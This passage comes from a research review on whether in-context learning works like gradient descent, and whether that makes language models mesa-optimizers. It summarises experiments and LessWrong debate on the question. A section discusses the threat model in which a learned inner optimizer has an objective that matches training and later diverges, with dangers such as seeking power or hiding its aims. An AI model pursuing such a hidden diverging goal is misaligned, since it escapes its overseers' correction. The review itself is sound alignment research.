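The two procedures also differ structurally, in what Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. When a model reads demonstrations, the change in a layer's attention output depends only on the layers below it. In finetuning, back-propagation makes the update to a layer depend on the layers above it as well.

They therefore designed a variant of gradient descent that respects the order of the layers. It sends each layer's attention output straight to the model's final output stage, which turns it into a prediction of the next token. The loss on that prediction updates only that layer's weights.

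The variant resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary finetuning did. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores, although both fell on AGNews. The variant's similarity was clearly higher than the untrained models' for attention scores, but for attention outputs it was lower than that of the model with trained embeddings on MR and Subj.

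Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are still low and that the improvement may have an irrelevant cause, such as the variant's larger gradients. They tested one model, mostly on sentiment data, and did not tune the learning rate for the new method. They also assume in their measures that every layer imitates its own finetuning, so the measures could miss a model in which only some layers do.

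### Order and output distributions

Shen and colleagues approached the question through the order of the demonstrations. Suppose some algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, meaning that a model trained with it always gives the same output as the original model with the demonstrations in its prompt. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be two orderings of the same demonstrations, and $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ the weights that the algorithm produces from them. Then for any query $x$,

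$$M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_A, x) - M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_B, x) = M_{\Theta_A}(x) - M_{\Theta_B}(x)$$

The proof only subtracts one equality from another. Gradient descent on the average loss over all the examples doesn't depend on their order, so the right-hand side is zero. In-context learning is known to be sensitive to order, so the left-hand side generally isn't zero. In-context learning therefore cannot be equivalent to this form of gradient descent.

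This is a valid argument against full-batch gradient descent, but Dai and colleagues trained on one example at a time. As Deutch and colleagues reply, order can matter in that case too.

Shen and colleagues tested methods in which order can matter: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch, and Adam, a common refinement of it. They gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews demonstrations in ten orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. In-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than finetuning with either method, and the same was true of Qwen-7B and GPT-J. However, they trained for 200 passes through the examples and measured every 20, and the finetuned models became less sensitive to order as training went on. Dai and colleagues made a single pass, where order should matter most, so this experiment doesn't test their version.

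Shen and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight demonstrations from four datasets and compared the finetuned model's ten most probable next tokens with those of the prompted model. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. The gap was similar when they finetuned only the value matrix of a single layer, and when they used models of other sizes, from 1.5 billion weights up.

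They also compared finetuned models with each other, at different learning rates and stages of training, and found little overlap between most pairs, except early in training. This makes the low overlap between finetuning and in-context learning less striking.

Finetuning also needed far more data than in-context learning. Its accuracy on AGNews was 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with fewer examples. On SST-2, its accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.75. Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results with eight examples to overfitting, and suggest that a prompted model may instead recognize the task and use what it already knows. This is good evidence that in-context learning differs from ordinary finetuning.

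### Newer models

The largest recent comparison avoids natural language, where a model may already know the task. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages generated by formal grammars to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They checked whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. Finetuning did better than in-context learning in most models on new strings from the same language, and the two did about equally well on related languages.

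Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether in-context learning and finetuning find the same strings difficult. The correlation between their losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew, so the two methods are most alike when both have learned little. The comparison covers only behavior, and even unrelated methods would likely show some correlation, because some strings may be harder for any learner.

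In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), two of whom had worked on the LLaMA-7B study, finetuned Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models to convergence on the same demonstrations they used in the prompts. The attention outputs after finetuning had little similarity to those during in-context learning, least of all in the middle layers. The finetuned models were also often overconfident. With four AGNews examples, Qwen3-4B had similar accuracy in context (30.0%) and after finetuning (27.9%), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.13 in context and 0.52 after finetuning.

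They then trained the weights to reproduce the in-context activations before finetuning as usual. With four SST2 examples, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 65.2% to 90.4%. Weight changes can therefore bring a model closer to its prompted behavior, but ordinary finetuning on the same examples does not produce them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) likewise reports that the two methods generalize differently from the same information, and that in-context learning does better in some cases.

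Other work partly supports a looser version of the idea. Gradient descent makes larger changes when the error is larger, so Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested whether surprising examples affect a language model more. Their examples used verbs that can take either of two constructions, as in "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". The model was more likely to reuse a construction after seeing it with a verb that rarely takes it than after seeing it with a verb that often does. They concluded that in-context learning involves error-driven updates. Gradient descent would produce this pattern, but so could Bayesian updating, in which surprising evidence also shifts beliefs more.

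In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, the same researchers (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) looked for the error signal inside Llama models. They extracted vectors from prompted models and added them to the activations of unprompted ones. The vectors contained information about how surprising the example had been, but this information did not affect the models' choice of construction. The vectors capture only part of in-context learning, so the error signal may operate in a part they miss.

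In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Yijia Dai (not Damai Dai), Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 pretrained language models sequences of symbols generated by hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state determines the probabilities of each symbol. They compared the language models' predictions with those of several known algorithms. One was gradient descent on a linear predictor that uses the last few symbols, rather than on the language model itself. No single algorithm matched the language models across all 75 settings and the range of sequence lengths tested.

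## Whether the paper shows that language models are mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger et al., addresses two questions: when a trained model will itself be an optimizer, including when it shouldn't be, and how its objective will differ from its training loss. The title of Dai et al.'s paper seemed to answer the first. If GPT runs gradient descent whenever someone gives it examples, then training on text has produced an optimizer that nobody designed. The second question then becomes urgent, because the optimizer's objective could match the training loss during training and diverge from it later.

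Dai and colleagues present their result as an explanation of in-context learning and a source of ideas for model design. They do not claim that it shows language models are mesa-optimizers. That safety interpretation came from other people, mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers discuss their work.

In those discussions, "mesa-optimizer" can mean a model that fits a small function to the examples in its prompt and discards it when the prompt ends. It can also mean a model that chooses its outputs for their effects, because it has a goal about how the world should be. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers both, since it doesn't restrict the objective. But most of the dangers that alignment researchers describe, such as seeking power or hiding one's aims, require a goal about the world.

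### The debate on LessWrong

The debate began with von Oswald and colleagues' regression study, which the LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* summarized. The AI researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) thought the summary gave too little prominence to its main point, which he described as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

Another commenter objected that much of the theory about optimizers doesn't apply to a system that never evaluates the real-world consequences of its outputs. Others replied that descending a regression loss still meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. If only power-seeking systems counted, they argued, then the gradient descent that trains neural networks wouldn't be an optimizer either. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it supports only the narrow claim about fitting data in a prompt.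 One participant accepted that limit but thought the result still mattered for safety because it weakens the argument that networks are unlikely to learn any internal optimizer, given how inefficient one would be. The result leaves open whether training favors optimizers with goals about the world over ones that merely predict well.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist rejected even the narrow claim, in a comment that the summary quotes. The comment called the label "vacuous" for a system that cannot adapt to a change of objective, because any program maximizes some function by doing whatever it does. The regression models compute one fixed formula, which happens to be the gradient of the squared error. Similarly, a program that doubles its input computes the derivative of $x^2$ but cannot differentiate anything else.

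The worked example from the derivation shows the difference. For the squared error, the layer's error signals were $1$ and $-2$. For the absolute error, they would need to be $1$ and $-1$, because only the direction of each error matters. Von Oswald and colleagues' layer would still produce $1$ and $-2$. One could build a different layer for the absolute error, but that layer would be just as fixed.

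The summary's author found this persuasive but wondered whether a circuit would count as an optimizer if the prompt could switch it among three losses. Something similar is possible in principle. According to the alignment survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues proved in 2023 that a single Transformer can select among learning algorithms based on the data in its prompt. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore strong against the models in the regression study, but much weaker against the idea that some Transformer could be an optimizer in a fuller sense.

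Dai and colleagues' paper came up later in the comments on the April 2024 post "How We Picture Bayesian Agents". The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that Transformers seem to take a step of gradient descent at runtime on an abstracted version of the problem, after pretraining has done most of what is needed by learning the abstractions. The LessWrong user abhayesian asked for a reference and doubted that this held for anything beyond "toy models trained on toy tasks". abhayesian pointed out that the regression study was too unlike LLaMA or GPT-4.

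Gwern answered with a list of eight more papers, including Dai et al., but admitted to not having read many of the related papers. (The same eight appear in the *‘attention ≈ SGD’ directory* on Gwern's website.) Their titles show that they don't all support the same conclusion. Two concern higher-order methods, such as Newton's, and one explains in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Gwern also quoted an earlier comment by abhayesian, who thought there was sufficient evidence for something close to gradient descent. The comment relied on two studies. Garg and colleagues trained Transformers that could learn small neural networks from examples about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent could, and Akyürek and colleagues read a linear model's weights out of a Transformer's activations. Neither study answers the objection about LLaMA and GPT-4, because both groups trained their own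 models for the purpose.

Dai and colleagues' paper was the most relevant item on the list because it studied existing GPT models. Blaine, the early critic whose objections to the noise baseline and the list of shared properties appear above, had already reviewed it harshly. Blaine works in research communications at the AI company Noeon Research and runs the group AI Safety Tokyo. Blaine had welcomed the regression study as something for "the mesa-optimizer people" to poke at, and hoped that Dai et al. would extend the result to GPT. Instead, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* concludes that Dai and colleagues had relabeled attention and "do not show that language models are mesa-optimizers". Blaine compared the relabeling to calling a rock in a pipe an optimizer because it reduces the flow of water. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with their bottle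 cap example.

The unfinished post *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* shows how readers could overestimate what this literature proved. Its author had argued that training would rarely discover looping optimization algorithms, and at first took a paper on gradient descent in Transformers as a refutation. The author later decided that it did not refute the argument, because it concerned a variant of gradient descent in simplified one-layer models trained on very particular problems.

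Another reader of that post objected that current AI systems search for good answers in long chains of thought. That may well make them optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But a chain of thought takes many forward passes, with the model reading its own output each time, whereas Dai and colleagues' claim is about what happens inside a single pass, so either claim could be true without the other.

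### Objective, candidates and search

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective, a set of candidate solutions and a search, and one can look for each in Dai et al.'s account.

To be a mesa-optimizer, the model would need an internal objective that ranks possible updates by how well each makes it answer the demonstrations. The regression construction has the squared error built into its weights, but Dai and colleagues identify no loss behind their error signals. Dherin and colleagues showed that one can write a loss for any update after the fact, but a loss derived from the update cannot have guided it.

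Language also makes the objective harder to specify. Blaine pointed out that GPT has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Examples of countries and capitals mainly indicate which question to answer, which "Germany" alone does not. In the regression studies, every problem has the same form and the same loss, so the model doesn't need to work out what kind of task it has. If much of in-context learning consists of working out the task, an account that starts from a known loss leaves much of it unexplained. Nostalgebraist similarly argued that the regression result cannot explain in-context learning if real models infer the objective from the context, though it could be relevant if they always descend one fixed objective, such as the loss for predicting text.

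Candidate solutions are easier to find, since every matrix that might be added to $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ could count as one. Unlike the candidates in finetuning, though, these aren't alternative versions of a single model, because each attention head has its own added matrix and $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ itself changes with the query.

Dai and colleagues also don't identify a search. Gradient descent doesn't have to compare many candidates, but each step must depend on how well the current candidate is doing. Finetuning sends the output error back to earlier layers, which a forward pass cannot do. Deutch and colleagues' layer-by-layer variant doesn't need this backward step, but it still uses the derivative of the softmax, which they think a single attention layer could not plausibly compute. A full simulation of finetuning seems to require a much more elaborate mechanism. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring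 Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* cites a 2023 proposal by Panigrahi and colleagues for a Transformer that can finetune another Transformer internally, but the inner model is smaller and the design extends the standard architecture.

Some evidence suggests that real language models refine a prediction from layer to layer. In a technique called the tuned lens, researchers train a separate linear predictor of the next token on each layer's activations, and the predictors are more accurate at later layers. When a commenter cited this to Blaine as evidence of iterative prediction, Blaine replied that any network would show the pattern, because later layers compute more useful features from earlier ones. An image classifier that detects lines, then eyes, then faces would also show it. The evidence would be more convincing if the same predictor worked at every layer, since the layers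 would then be updating a prediction in a shared format. In practice, a predictor loses some accuracy when it is moved to another layer, and it tends to lose more the farther it is moved. Even a predictor that transferred perfectly would not show that the layers follow a gradient.

Dai et al.'s algebra applies to every prompt, even one with no demonstrations, so the supposed optimizer carries over to different tasks in a trivial sense. A more informative test would keep the demonstrations and change what counts as a good answer, for instance by penalizing one kind of mistake much more heavily. An optimizer that could adapt to new objectives would then produce a different update. Dai et al. did not vary the objective, so their experiments don't show whether the supposed optimizer meets nostalgebraist's criterion.

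The remaining evidence for an optimizer is the measured similarity between in-context learning and finetuning. Deutch et al. also found similarity in untrained models, which weakens this evidence because similarity there can't come from learned mesa-optimization. Their results don't rule out an optimizer in trained models, however. The similarity scores and this objection both concern only the narrow kind of optimizer. Dai et al. did not test whether GPT has goals about the world.

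### A better case in small models

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) identified all three parts in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, a follow-up to the regression study. They also removed a major difference from language models by training their Transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, rather than to solve regression problems from labelled examples. In the simplest version, each item $s_t$ is a vector, and the next item is $W^* s_t$ plus some noise, where $W^*$ is a matrix. Every sequence has a new random $W^*$, so the model can't memorize it and has to infer it from the sequence so far.

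Their hypothesis is that the model represents its own estimate $\Phi$ of that matrix in its activations and improves it by reducing the error on the items it has already seen:

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

The objective is $L_t$, the candidates are the possible matrices $\Phi$, and the search consists of gradient steps. The evidence is very strong for models with one layer of linear attention, because the trained layer carries out one such step almost exactly. In models with six of these layers, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters per head in each layer with 16 with almost no loss in performance, though they found the resulting algorithm hard to interpret.

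For full Transformers with softmax, the evidence is less direct. The first layer joins neighboring items into input-target pairs, in effect building a training set. Von Oswald and colleagues compared the model with an algorithm they derived by hand, whose settings they tuned for performance rather than to imitate the model. Most of the algorithm's layers transform the inputs so that a single gradient step comes close to the least-squares answer. As the context grows, the prediction error of a seven-layer Transformer falls in almost the same way as that of seven steps of the algorithm. Linear predictors trained on the Transformer's activations could also recover the next item better at later layers. Blaine's caution about the tuned lens applies here too, but the predictors could also recover the transformed inputs, which is a more specific prediction of the theory.

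Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether the trained models' learning transfers to a new task. They gave the models ordinary regression examples, ordered $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The models improved with more examples, although they had never been trained on this task. But they did worse than they could have because they still paired every item with the next one. They learned from correct pairs such as $x_1 \to y_1$, but also from meaningless ones such as $y_1 \to x_2$. With $N$ examples there are $N-1$ meaningless pairs. Finetuning a special separator token reduced the problem. The search therefore carried over to the new task, but the objective remained the one learned in training, which was wrong for this task. This is a small, harmless case of what Hubinger and colleagues worry about. It also fits nostalgebraist's complaint that such models cannot change their objective.

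*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, even in such simple settings, the trained model does not in general perform ordinary gradient descent on the least-squares problem. It also proves that training produces a one-step gradient method for that problem if the data meet a certain condition.

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their system as "a concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and call for more work outside their controlled setting. Their results make it more plausible that training a model to predict text could produce an optimizer, since training on simpler sequences produced one here, but they don't show that this has happened in language models. Text lacks the simple linear rule that made least squares a good strategy for these sequences. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* also treats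 the question as open for language models. Its discussion of mesa-optimization cites the regression studies but not Dai et al.

### An optimizer added by design

The same research group also designed a "mesa-layer", which replaces attention with an explicit optimization. The layer finds the matrix that best maps keys to values over the context so far, with a penalty on large entries. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) made this layer practical for language models and trained models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights on ordinary text. The layer optimizes with a standard numerical solver, the conjugate gradient method, usually in 30 steps. If the solver stops once its answer is accurate enough, it needs about nine steps on average for the same performance.

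These models optimize something internally, but von Oswald and colleagues built the optimizer into them. They note that training determines the objectives but not the optimizers, because it sets the matrices that produce the keys and values. MesaNet is therefore not evidence that training an ordinary GPT model on text creates an optimizer, though it shows that language models can use one well. The objective is again narrow, since the layer only fits values to keys within the current text.

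The comparison with ordinary Transformers gives mixed evidence on whether Transformers do something similar. In the 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues reasoned that if Transformers approximate this optimization, a layer that performs it exactly should improve them. At 1 billion weights, MesaNet matched a Transformer's average perplexity, and on word-unscrambling tasks with 100 demonstrations it scored 10.1% to the Transformer's 7.0%. But the Transformer was better at translation from examples and much better at retrieving information from its context, with 52.3% accuracy to MesaNet's 41.8%. Fitting a linear map to the context therefore doesn't fully replace what ordinary attention does in those tasks.
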